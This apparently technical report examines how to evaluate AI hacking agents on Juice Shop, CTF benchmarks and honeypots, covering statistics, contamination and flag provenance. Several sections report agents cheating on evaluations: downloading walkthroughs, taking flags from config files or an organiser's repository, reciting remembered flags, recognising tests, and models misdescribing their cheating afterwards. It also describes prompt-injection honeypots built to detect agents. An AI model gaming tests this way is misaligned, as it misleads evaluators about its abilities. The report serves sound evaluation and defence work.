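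A claim about web hacking in general needs more than repeated runs. For a test in which each of n independent tasks gets K attempts, Miller divides the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

variance = (V(tasks) + V(runs)/K) / n

V(tasks) reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and V(runs) reflects how much the result on one task varies between attempts. More attempts per task reduce only the contribution of V(runs). In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two attempts per task reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. McGrath's 100 attempts at each of eight Juice Shop challenges therefore give a precise result for those eight but much less information about the other challenges.

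If two models attempt the same tasks, some of this uncertainty cancels out. The evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of the differences. A task that is hard for both then has little effect on the comparison. Miller calculates that this method can cut the variance by a third when the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

All of Juice Shop's challenges also share the same code, login system and publicly available solutions. For a claim about other web applications, Juice Shop is therefore a single cluster. Results from one cluster give no information about how much applications differ, so no formula can produce a confidence interval for that claim. An evaluator who wants to make the claim should spend part of the budget on other applications, even if this means fewer runs on each.

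## Checking whether the agent earned its successes

Repeated runs measure how often an agent succeeds, but not how it succeeds. If the model remembers a published solution, the agent may succeed in all 100 runs, and the narrow confidence interval will make the result look very reliable. Evaluators therefore need to check flag provenance, which is how the agent obtained a correct answer. Juice Shop shows no flags in its ordinary setup, but evaluators still need to check how the agent achieved each solve that Juice Shop counts.

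### Routes to a correct answer

A model can repeat a solution from its training data, and an agent can look one up during the run. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GPT-5 downloading walkthroughs of Cybench challenges and searching them for text in the format of a flag. Blocking internet access prevents an agent from looking up solutions, but the model can still repeat those it remembers from training.

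Sometimes the test environment contains the answer. CAISI's agents found one Cybench solution in a configuration file that should not have held it. In Juice Shop, an open URL that returns the source code would be a similar leak. Progress restored from an earlier visit can also mark a challenge as solved when the agent hasn't solved it.

Guessing rarely works on a well-made flag. All 14 models in CAISI's logs tried to guess Cybench flags, and none succeeded. Guessing is more likely to work on the Juice Shop challenges that ask for the name of a vulnerable library, because the number of well-known ones is limited.

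An agent may also find an easier path than the one the evaluator intended. In CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on published flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by sending a specially constructed request. It instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that the agent succeeded through such shortcuts in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs for its internal version of CVE-Bench. McGrath's models likewise reused a valid administrator token to pass the Juice Shop challenge on cracking a signing key. Reusing the token took real attacking skill, so a success by an unintended path can still be evidence of hacking ability, though it doesn't show that the agent can use the technique the task was meant to test.

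### Why Juice Shop is especially exposed

Juice Shop's source code is public, OWASP's guide gives solutions to every challenge, and many users have posted walkthroughs. ZAP's developers publish a list of the shop's addresses. Makers of AI tools also publish their results. The documentation for Shannon, for example, points to the tool's full report on Juice Shop, which has more than 20 serious findings. Future models may well train on the reports of earlier agents.

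For *How To Evaluate AI-Assisted And AI-Driven Testing Systems And Tools*, Terra Security gave several models only the shop's name and asked what vulnerabilities to expect. All of them named types of flaws and where to find them. Some of these answers are little evidence of memorization, because anyone would suspect SQL injection in the login form or search box of a practice shop. But Claude also gave the exact address that handles logins and a working attack for it, which looks much more like memory of this application.

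The distinction matters because a real attacker has general knowledge too. An agent that tries injection in a search box because search boxes often have this flaw is using knowledge that works on other software. If the agent instead goes straight to a hidden page because it remembers the address from a walkthrough, the success is almost no evidence that it could hack other applications. The security company Endor Labs similarly argues that remembering an existing fix is fine in ordinary coding work but spoils a test of whether the agent can reason from the code in front of it. With published flaws in real software, even specific recall can be legitimate, since an attacker could use it against any company running the affected version.

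Before the agent attacks anything, evaluators can test whether its model has memorised the benchmark. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a test that gave GPT-4.1 the first part of each sample in the AgentDojo benchmark and compared the model's continuation with the original. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested three models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of numbered code samples. The models saw only each sample's file name and had to say whether the code was vulnerable. They were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time, no better than chance.

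So models do not necessarily memorise public tests, but the labels of numbered samples are much harder to memorise than Juice Shop's challenges, which have names and whole articles written about them. An evaluator could give a model a challenge's name alone and ask for the address and method, or supply half a paragraph of Kimminich's guide and ask for the rest. Passing these tests would be good evidence of contamination, but a model that fails may still have memorised the method without the wording.

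### Tracing flags to their source

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a Hack The Box collection. The models, among the strongest available at the time, were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from American companies, and Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 from Chinese companies. All ran in D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planner assigns work to other agents, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

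The auditing framework CTF-ABACUS turns each log into a single sequence of steps, each containing one command and its output. A judge model labels every step with a penetration testing phase and a technique. For web challenges, the techniques come from OWASP's testing guide and Top Ten. The framework then locates the first step that actually exploits the target, the first appearance of the flag, and the submission. A program can find the flag and the submission by matching text, but the judge has to decide which step, if any, was the exploit.

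A run counts as a genuine solve if the flag appears in the environment after an exploit. If the flag appears there without a prior exploit, the run counts as an "undemonstrated exploit", which usually means the flag was exposed. If the flag came from an outside source, the run counts as looked up. If the flag appears only in the model's reasoning, people read the run and decide whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

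Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each labeled every run, and the published results mostly use Claude's labels. Security researchers also judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" labels.

After Milner and colleagues excluded 47 unusable runs, 1,056 flags remained. The counts below follow from the percentages and totals in the paper.

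| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked in the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags with a demonstrated attack ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the benchmark with the highest share. Counting only these flags lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper reports these drops in per cent, but they must be percentage points, because 27.1% of all flags lacked a demonstrated attack and relative drops would have to average about that much.

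The stricter rule also changed the models' order. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60, although it varied widely between benchmarks. With six models, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 would result if, for example, one model fell three places, another rose two and a third rose one. The size of the correction depended more on the benchmark, which explained 3.7% of the variation between runs, than on the model, which explained 0.2%, less than chance would be expected to produce with six models. Most of the variation therefore has some other source.

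### What the audit can and cannot detect

These results are mainly evidence of exposed flags and a strict scoring rule. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and judged that the model had recalled only 9 and worked out 115. Those 115 make up 40% of the flags that the strict rule rejects. Many of them probably deserved credit, because a model that deciphers a message in its reasoning has solved a cryptography puzzle, even if it never ran a program.

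Some of the 151 exposed flags may also be legitimate. In an easy challenge, reading a file may be the whole task, and Milner and colleagues accept that even a human reviewer can't always tell a simple exploit from a shortcut. The human check of this label also covers few cases. If the sample reflected the overall mix, it contained about 15 undemonstrated exploits, and the researchers confirmed 13 of them. The Wilson interval for that proportion is 62% to 96%.

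Using models as judges is another weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 was both a judge and one of the models tested, and the other judge came from the same company as GPT-5.5. Having two judges from different companies reduces the risk of favouritism, but both may make the same mistakes.

None of the four benchmarks included Juice Shop. CTF-ABACUS checks whether an attack came before the flag, but not whether the model worked out the attack or recalled it. If a model recalls a walkthrough and carries out each step against the real target, the run is labeled a genuine solve. The nine recalled flags therefore count only remembered answers, and remembered methods could be far more common. This limitation matters a great deal for Juice Shop because its guide mostly teaches methods.

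Before the test, a person or script should confirm that every challenge is solvable from the agent's position, since a broken target can otherwise add to the score. Milner and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent took a shortcut after the real task had become impossible. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and gave the flag from memory. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach a web target and found the flag in the organisers' public repository.

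### How often agents look for answers

Estimates of lookup vary widely. Hamin and Edelman found that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. In CTF-ABACUS, recall and lookup together account for 1.6% of flags. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Model Cheats* that 37.1% of successes involved cheating when they gave 22 models no rule against it.

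Kouremetis and colleagues used 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty and gave the agents dedicated web search tools. They counted a success as cheated if the agent had at any point searched for the challenge by name or looked for the flag in its own system, even if the search didn't produce the answer. Milner and colleagues checked only where the flag first appeared. CAISI's logs came mostly from older models, and only o3 and GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge this way. The 37.1% is therefore best read as measuring how often successful agents tried a shortcut, not how many successes depended on one.

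In the same study, adding a plain rule to the instructions against looking up solutions or reading the flag from the test system reduced the number of cheated successes from 78 to 30. A sterner version that threatened automatic failure reduced it to 11. The average rate of clean successes rose from 26.1% with no rule to 36.0% with the plain rule and 34.4% with the stern one.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges with no rule, but only 8 of those successes were clean. With the plain rule it passed 20, all of them clean. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination once and estimate that chance could shift a result by about four tasks, so the rise from 8 to 20 clean successes is too large to dismiss as chance. The model could evidently solve many of the tasks for which it had first looked for an answer. An evaluator who only deletes suspicious successes may therefore badly underestimate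 the agent's ability. It is better to close the shortcut and run those tasks again.

### Results on fresh and unpublished challenges

Agents can't remember or look up solutions to new challenges. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in five live competitions in 2025. All the agents entered through one team account, and a program between them and the competition forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge. The program kept a separate record for each agent, so one agent's success didn't stop the others from getting credit for the same challenge.

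The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of 180 older ones from NYU CTF Bench, which were taken from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. All six combinations of model and harness did more than twice as well on the old set. Lee and colleagues suspect contamination but cannot separate its effect from that of difficulty. The competitions' official weights suggest that the two sets were about equally hard, but each weight applies to a whole event and is a poor guide to the difficulty of single tasks.

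They also tried telling the agent not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge. For two of the models, the success rate on the old set fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weak evidence of contamination, because the instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge, and there is no way to check that a model has ignored something it remembers.

The evidence on looking up answers is stronger. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its success rate on the old challenges across the three models rose from 12.59% (68 solves) to 24.07% (130 solves). The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other 8, so looking up answers could explain the entire gain of 62 solves. In one case, the agent installed one of the benchmark's software packages and read the flag from it. However, the harness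 encouraged searching by starting every task with a web search.

The 6.3% figure is out of date as a measure of ability. It comes from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three attempts per task. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a participant in that year's BSidesSF competition reports that 16 teams solved every challenge and that the top ten had automated the whole process. The participant says Claude Code and Codex could solve everything except a few challenges that required internet research. This is one competitor's impression, but it shows that agents can now solve new challenges as well as old ones. Difficulty matters as well as freshness. Anthropic reports that in March 2025 Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges in PicoCTF, a live competition for high school students.

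Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, used 30 web challenges from the XBOW suite. The suite has no official solutions, so they solved each challenge by hand to be able to follow what the agents were doing. Their best purpose-built system and Claude Code each solved 19 challenges, but the comparison was uneven. The purpose-built system, running GPT-5, got credit for a challenge if any of three runs succeeded, while Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, had only one run. The purpose-built system succeeded in 53 of its 90 individual runs (59%).

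That system's planner identified the right flaw in 23 tasks, and the system exploited 19 of them. In seven of its 11 failures, therefore, the planner didn't recognise the flaw. Juice Shop's guide reveals which flaw to look for, so a model that remembers the guide could gain a lot even without help in carrying out the attack. The study can't show how large the gain would be, because it had no matching tasks with published solutions. The code of the XBOW applications is also public, and newer models may have seen it in training.

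### Remedies and their limits

Happe and Cito suggest randomising a testbed's usernames, passwords, host names and file paths each time it starts. A remembered password or flag then no longer works. Randomisation does little against a remembered method, because an agent that knows which form has the flaw can still attack it.

Happe and Cito also recommend canaries, which are unique strings placed in a benchmark and its documentation. If a model can complete the string, its training data probably included the material. A canary can detect contamination, but it prevents it only if AI companies search for the string and remove the pages that contain it. Adding one to Juice Shop's guide today wouldn't affect existing copies, and other people's walkthroughs wouldn't include it.

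A stronger check is to test the agent on an altered copy of the application. The evaluator can rename URLs and fields, move a flaw to another form or change the order of the steps, so that a remembered solution no longer works. These changes take substantial programming work, which someone has to repeat for each new version of the application. They can also accidentally make a challenge easier or harder, or break the code that detects a solve.

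A private target has no published solutions, at least until someone leaks it. But outsiders can't check the result, and a vendor can choose a target that suits its own product. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests a compromise in which developers share solutions only on request. Live competitions are open to everyone but happen only once, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

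In its cyber evaluations, CAISI now lets agents use the internet only to visit approved sites and install software packages. These limits would not prevent every shortcut, since one of Lee and colleagues' agents got its flag by installing a package. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to approve packages individually or preinstall everything the agent needs.

Auditing an agent's logs can reveal lookups and exposed answers that these measures miss. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models review each log and a program combines their scores. The reviewers were much more reliable when given the intended solution. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge overlooked evidence in logs of more than 100 messages, so they added a text search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

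Simpler methods don't work well. Milner and colleagues tried classifying the command that produced the flag by its keywords, but the classifier marked 29.0% of the unsupported successes as suspect, along with 28.2% of those with a demonstrated attack. Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that when asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

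Audits are weakest at detecting recall, which may leave no sign in the log. On Juice Shop, if an agent attacks an obscure address before seeing it in any page or script, the model probably remembered it.

### A paired test of Juice Shop

The direct way to measure the effect of recall is to give the same agent the original Juice Shop and an altered copy. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

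The evaluator could select 40 challenges and build a private counterpart for each, with the same class of flaw and number of steps but a different location, addresses and data. A third version, identical to the original except for its name and logo, would show whether the agent relies on recognising the brand. The agent would use the same harness and budget on all three, with no internet access and no view of the source code or list of challenges. Each run would start with a fresh container. Conde and colleagues advise running such comparisons in parallel, because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name.

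A lower score on the altered copy might only mean that the new challenges are harder. To check this, the evaluator could recruit security testers who have never used Juice Shop and randomly assign half of them to each version. The effect of recall is then

recall effect = (agent on original − agent on altered) − (people on original − people on altered)

Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60% while the newcomers' rate falls from 50% to 45%. The estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. A second measure, taken from the logs, would be the number of times the agent requests an address that exists only in the original. Common addresses, such as that of a login page, would not count because the agent could guess them.

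A test with forty challenges could detect a model that depends heavily on the published solutions, but it could easily miss an advantage of five percentage points. If the agent's change in success rate varied between challenges with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average change would extend about 9 points either way (1.96 × 30/√40). Variation among the human testers and links between challenges would widen it further.

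## Using honeypots and deceptive targets in evaluations

Researchers use honeypots to measure how good selected agents are at attacking, to count AI attackers on the open internet, and to test whether an agent notices deception. A result from one of these measurements is weak evidence about the other two.

A honeypot used as a fixed target, as in Erdem's 400 runs, measures ability because the evaluator chooses the agents and knows how often each one tried and how often it succeeded.

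A honeypot on the open internet measures how much attackers use AI agents, not how well those agents can hack. If it records few AI agents, attackers may prefer older tools or other targets, even if capable agents are available. The operator also can't calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents looked at the honeypot and left.

In a test of deception, the evaluator chooses the agents and counts how often they identify a decoy, or observes how they react to false information. An agent may be good at handling deception but poor at exploiting flaws, or the other way round.

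### Counting AI attackers on the open internet

In 2024, Palisade Research put a honeypot online to detect AI agents. Reworr and Volkov (2025) explain in *LLM Agent Honeypot* that they modified Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a remote-login server, and ran it at 10 internet addresses in various countries.

The sensor relied on prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model will read and may follow as an instruction. Reworr and Volkov put such text in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. The text was an instruction to run an unusual command, and a visitor who ran it then got a request to reveal its original instructions. An ordinary attack script can't interpret these requests, so a visitor who complies is probably a language model or a person. Reworr and Volkov used response times to tell these two apart. Their own test agents,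 built on GPT-4o, usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read the text and type an answer. Reworr and Volkov counted a visitor who followed the injected text as a "potential" AI agent and one who also replied quickly as "confirmed".

In about three months, the sensor recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 potential agents. The website of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed agents in its latest counts, which run to December 2025. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

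*Hunting for AI Hackers*, an early post about the project, concludes that criminals had barely begun to use AI agents for mass hacking. That was a fair reading at the time, but the ratio of roughly one detection per 1.2 million interactions exaggerates how rare the agents were. Most of the interactions were automated login attempts, and a single address made more than 156,000 of them. The share of attackers that used AI could therefore be much higher than the share of interactions that came from AI.

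The count is also a lower bound. The sensor missed any agent that ignored the injected text, and a model that reasons for ten seconds before each command would fail the speed test. It also could not detect attacks aimed at particular victims. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work. Palisade Research's sensor was running at the time, but the group had no reason to target it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want operators of existing honeypots to start recording AI activity, because governments have almost no data on how often such attacks happen.

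### Identifying the model and harness behind an attack

A honeypot would be more useful to evaluators if it also showed which models and harnesses attackers use, since those combinations are the most worth testing. Normally its operator sees only the requests and commands that arrive, but occasionally an attacker reveals the model and harness by mistake. The security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker had left logs and configuration files exposed.

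Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried to identify the attacking software from this limited evidence, a practice known as fingerprinting. They first showed that prompt injection no longer works well for this. In 30 runs with five recent models, injected text asking for the model's name never got the true name, and every agent recognised the text as an injection. Some still sent empty or invented answers, so a sensor that needs only a response of some kind might have detected them. But many agents concluded that the server was a trap.

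Pasquini and colleagues instead required the agent to provide the information in exchange for something it was seeking. One of their decoys offers credentials for a set of electricity substations. To get them, the visitor must name its model when it connects and then write several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. In the comparison with prompt injection, the agent gave its true model name in 14 of 15 runs with this method.

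The main experiment covered 15 models and seven kinds of attack task. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, mostly names of retired models such as GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues therefore ignored a list of common false names and accepted the first valid name that remained, which was correct in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. For runs without a valid name, they compared the agent's writing with samples from each model. This comparison alone identified the right model in about half of the runs, versus 7% for random guessing. Combining the two methods identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

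Identifying the harness required a different decoy. Harnesses differ in whether they hide parts of passwords from the model, how long they wait for a slow command, and whether they run several commands at once. These differences show up in the requests that reach the decoy, and Pasquini and colleagues used them to name the correct one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. The evidence was conclusive in 44% of runs. In most of the others, they relied on weaker signs that the model itself could have produced.

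These figures overstate how sure an attribution can be in practice. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a particular false name, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The agents' writing still identified the right model in 77% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues suggest ignoring a declared name if they have no writing sample from that model. This raised the combined accuracy of the two methods to 79%. But all the false names in their test belonged to models outside their collection of 15, and an attacker who claimed to be one of those 15 would pass this check.

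The laboratory tests also used each model about equally often, which real attackers do not. Suppose that 1% of attacks use a certain model and that the method is right 92% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly across the other 14 models, it will wrongly attribute about 0.6% of all other attacks to this one. Only 62% of the attacks attributed to this model will then have come from it. An attribution to a rarely used model is therefore a lead to check against other evidence, such as the provider's records. Even a correct attribution does not identify the person using the model.

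### Web honeypots run by a language model

A simple honeypot replies according to fixed rules, so attackers soon recognize it as fake. A honeypot that uses a real system is more convincing, but an attacker might take it over. A language model offers a compromise because it can invent plausible replies to almost any request without exposing a real system.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) tested this approach with imitations of 16 small web applications. The language model received the application's API specification and wrote a reply to each request. The study compared five inexpensive models in this role with rule-based honeypots. The attackers were Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and a simple harness that ran either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent had a goal, such as changing the administrator's password, and a budget of $10 per run. It was told that the application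 might be a honeypot and could stop if it concluded that it was.

The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the honeypots run by language models and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. Vero and colleagues use the number of requests as a rough measure of how much a defender can learn about the attacker. It doesn't measure the agent's skill, because the honeypots contained nothing to break into. An agent that sent 100 requests had only taken longer to give up than one that sent 20.

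Separate control runs measured skill on working copies of the same applications with a real flaw. Claude Code reached its goal in 98.8% of these runs and Gemini CLI in 88.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Claude Code was running, succeeded in only 68.8% of runs in the simple harness. Without this control, a reader couldn't tell whether an agent left a honeypot early because it was suspicious or because it was a weak attacker.

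The real applications also served to measure false alarms, because an agent that labels 40% of honeypots and 40% of real applications as decoys is only guessing. The agents identified an average of 24% of the honeypots run by language models and the great majority of the rule-based ones. Gemini CLI had a higher detection rate than the other agents, but it flagged real applications at a similarly high rate, so its labels were of little use.

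Keeping an agent busy often made the honeypot easier to recognise. When Vero and colleagues instructed the honeypot to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average rose to 101.9 requests and the detection rate rose to 45%. When they told the honeypot to try prompt injection, agents detected it half the time and sent an average of only 49.1 requests.

On average, an attack cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypot, although attacks using the cheap Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cost less. Slow replies are a bigger problem. The median delay was between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds, depending on the model, and agents often gave the delay as a reason for suspicion. In a further test with Gemini CLI, a faster model cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, and reusing stored replies cut it to 0.2 seconds. But the stored replies sometimes didn't fit the conversation, which may be why the detection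 rate rose from 50% to 79%.

### Falsified replies from Juice Shop

In a honeypot, every reply is false, so it is hard to tell which one misled the agent. Chen and colleagues designed ATOBench to change one kind of reply at a time on a target with real flaws. They placed a copy of Juice Shop 20.1.1 behind a proxy. The proxy passed on the agent's requests unchanged, and the server carried them out as usual. In half of the runs, the proxy altered certain replies before the agent saw them.

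The proxy hid three flaws. When SQL injection succeeded in the login form or product search, the proxy returned a failed login or an empty list of results, respectively. When the agent opened another customer's basket, the proxy made it look like the agent's own, empty basket. The third flaw is that Juice Shop's login tokens contain the user's password hash, the scrambled form in which the shop stores the password. The proxy removed the hash and re-signed the token so that it still worked.

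An agent could always get a true reply. The proxy altered only the first two views of the other customer's basket and only the first login token, so repeating the step would eventually produce one. With SQL injection, the proxy altered every reply to the forms of attack it recognised, so the agent could get past it only by writing the attack differently. Chen and colleagues confirmed that this was possible.

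They tested GPT-5.5 and four Chinese models (Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2), all in Claude Code. Each model attempted each flaw in 15 pairs of runs, for 225 pairs in total. In each pair, one run received true replies and the other received falsified replies. The prompt named the general area to test but not the location of the flaw. Agents could make up to 40 tool calls in 40 minutes, or 70 calls in 50 minutes for the basket.

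A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained evidence of the flaw and reported it, and the log supported the claim. Two judge models assessed every report without being told which model had written it or whether the replies were true. They agreed on 416 of the 450 reports, a third judge settled the rest, and a human expert checked them all.

| Flaw | Replies falsified | Success with true replies | Success with falsified replies |
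|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | All that the proxy recognised | 44.0% | 0% |
| Another customer's basket | First two | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password hash in login token | First one | 84.0% | 58.7% |

No model produced a supported finding of SQL injection when the proxy falsified the replies. Compared with the matching run, the median run had 14 more actions after the first affected reply and 9 more repetitions of earlier actions. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a different kind of injection, a different part of the shop or another independent check, without finding proof. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help either.

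The login token gave almost the opposite result. In 45 of the 75 runs with falsified replies, the agent still obtained a token containing the hash, and in 44 of those it wrote a supported report.

These results don't show that agents are worse at verifying SQL injection than the other two flaws. The proxy falsified every reply about SQL injection, while agents that tried a few more times got true replies about the basket or the token. To compare the flaws fairly, Chen and colleagues would have to falsify the same number of replies for each.

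The agents' failure to report SQL injection was also understandable, since everything they saw suggested that the attack had failed. A company that relied on such a report would still be left with a serious vulnerability. Juice Shop's challenge counter would probably have recorded many of these attacks as successes, because the server had carried them out before the proxy changed the reply. An evaluator who used the counter could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who read the reports on the same runs.

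The extra activity is also a reason to interpret Honeyval's count of requests cautiously, because an agent that repeats itself sends many requests without the defender learning much from them.

### What matched runs isolate

On its own, a score of 0% on SQL injection could mean that the models didn't know the technique, that the harness was unsuitable or that the budget was too small. The matched runs rule out these explanations because the models succeeded in 44% of runs with the same harness, budget and target but true replies. Falsifying the replies therefore lowered the success rate by an estimated 44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 54.7).

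To compare what the agents did after the same event, Chen and colleagues also lined up each pair at the first reply that the proxy altered, or would have altered, and counted actions only from that point. Otherwise, an agent that took a long time to find the login form would have appeared to react strongly to deception it had not yet encountered.

Matching doesn't remove chance, because the two runs in a pair are still separate attempts and an agent can fail the second for no particular reason. This affects another of their measures, retention. Of the agents that succeeded with true replies, it is the share that also succeeded in the matching run with falsified ones. For the basket task, retention was 13 of 21, or 62%. Deception doesn't explain all of the other 38%, because the success rate on this task was only 45% even with true replies, so many agents would have failed a second run anyway.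 A second run with true replies in each set would have shown how many. For SQL injection, retention was 0 of 22, which is far too low to be chance.

The same design would suit other questions about Juice Shop. For example, an evaluator could compare matched runs with and without the success notifications to measure how much agents depend on them.

### When an agent recognises a decoy or a test

An evaluator who uses a decoy usually assumes that the agent will take it for a real system. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested how much the agent's belief depends on what it knows. They ran three models against 11 network setups and collected 1,544 attack reports. Half of the design used an ordinary prompt, and the other half used the same prompt with a description of known signs of honeypots and how to interpret them.

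The agents correctly identified 19% of the honeypots with the ordinary prompt and 97% with the specific clues. With the clues, they wrongly flagged the real service only 0.7% of the time. The difference was largest for decoys that imitate industrial equipment, where the rate rose from 11% to 97%. The same signs appeared in the agents' observations about equally often under both prompts, so the agents without the clues had seen the evidence but had not taken it as a sign of deception.

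The 97% figure applies to well-known open-source honeypots whose weaknesses researchers had already documented, and the prompt included a rule for classifying them. It shows that agents can reliably apply such knowledge, but not that they would recognise an unfamiliar decoy. Most of the decoys imitated remote-login servers or industrial systems, so the figure may not hold for web shops. Agents in Honeyval had a general warning but no specific clues. They still noticed most of the crude honeypots, but missed most of the better ones.

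Attackers have a good reason to teach their agents to recognize honeypots. In a small test in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), agents that avoided suspected decoys broke into more real machines for the same money. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, adds that models can learn to find the signs of a honeypot automatically. Honeypot sensors may therefore miss the more careful attackers, and a falling count of AI agents could mean either that fewer people are using them or that the agents have become better at avoiding honeypots.

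Recognition can also distort tests of ability, raising or lowering the score. An agent that identifies its target as a trap may stop, and the evaluator will record a failure unrelated to its hacking skill. An agent that recognises Juice Shop can infer that flaws exist, that nobody will be harmed and perhaps where to look. It may keep trying longer than it would on a real shop, or agree to an attack it would otherwise refuse.

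Small oversights can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In 20 of the 60 runs in which Pasquini and colleagues compared their decoy with prompt injection, the agent looked up the name of the machine it was attacking and found that it contained the word "trap". They left those runs out when they counted how many agents had become suspicious. Before a test, an evaluator can look for similar clues in the names of machines, files and accounts that the agent could find.

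Evaluators can count how many agents said in the logs that the target was a decoy or a test, but an agent may suspect this without writing it down. Asking agents at the end can instead overcount suspicion, because the question itself can suggest the idea. When Pasquini and colleagues interviewed the agents after the attack, two of the nine called the request for a model name suspicious, although none had treated it as hostile during the attack.

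A better approach is to run the same agent on the same real target with and without a warning that it might be a honeypot. Vero and colleagues did this with their vulnerable applications. The warning raised Claude Code's success rate from 92.5% to 98.8% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the simple harness from 55.0% to 68.8%, while the two agents running Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse. With 80 runs for each figure, even the largest of these changes could be due to chance. So far there is no good evidence that a general warning makes agents worse at attacking real flaws, but the effect could be different on a target as famous as Juice Shop.

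## Comparing scores from different test environments

In Dhakal and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness solved 92.3% of the XBOW suite. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in the same harness on simulated networks of several machines, where it solved only 16.1% of the web exploitation tasks. Since the model and harness were the same, the lower score reflects how much harder the second test was.

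Suppose one new agent scores 80% on the XBOW suite and another scores 40% on AgentCyberRange's web tasks. The second agent is probably better, because it beat GPT-5.5 on AgentCyberRange's web tasks and the first did not beat GPT-5.5 on XBOW. Without GPT-5.5's results, we could not rank the agents from these two percentages. The percentages could differ because one set of tasks is harder, because the tasks need different skills, or because the evaluators measured success under different conditions.

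### Harder tasks

He et al. averaged the best success rates reported on hacking benchmarks in each year. The average fell from 30% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and to below 15% in 2025–2026. It fell even though models improved greatly over this period, because researchers had moved from single capture-the-flag tasks to harder tests, in which agents had to exploit published flaws in real software or carry out attacks across several machines.

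The averages are rough. The 2023 average comes from a single benchmark, InterCode, and the 2024 average comes from five. The survey's list for 2025–2026 also includes Erdem's study, in which the best model succeeded in 85% of runs, so an average below 15% must depend heavily on which results it includes.

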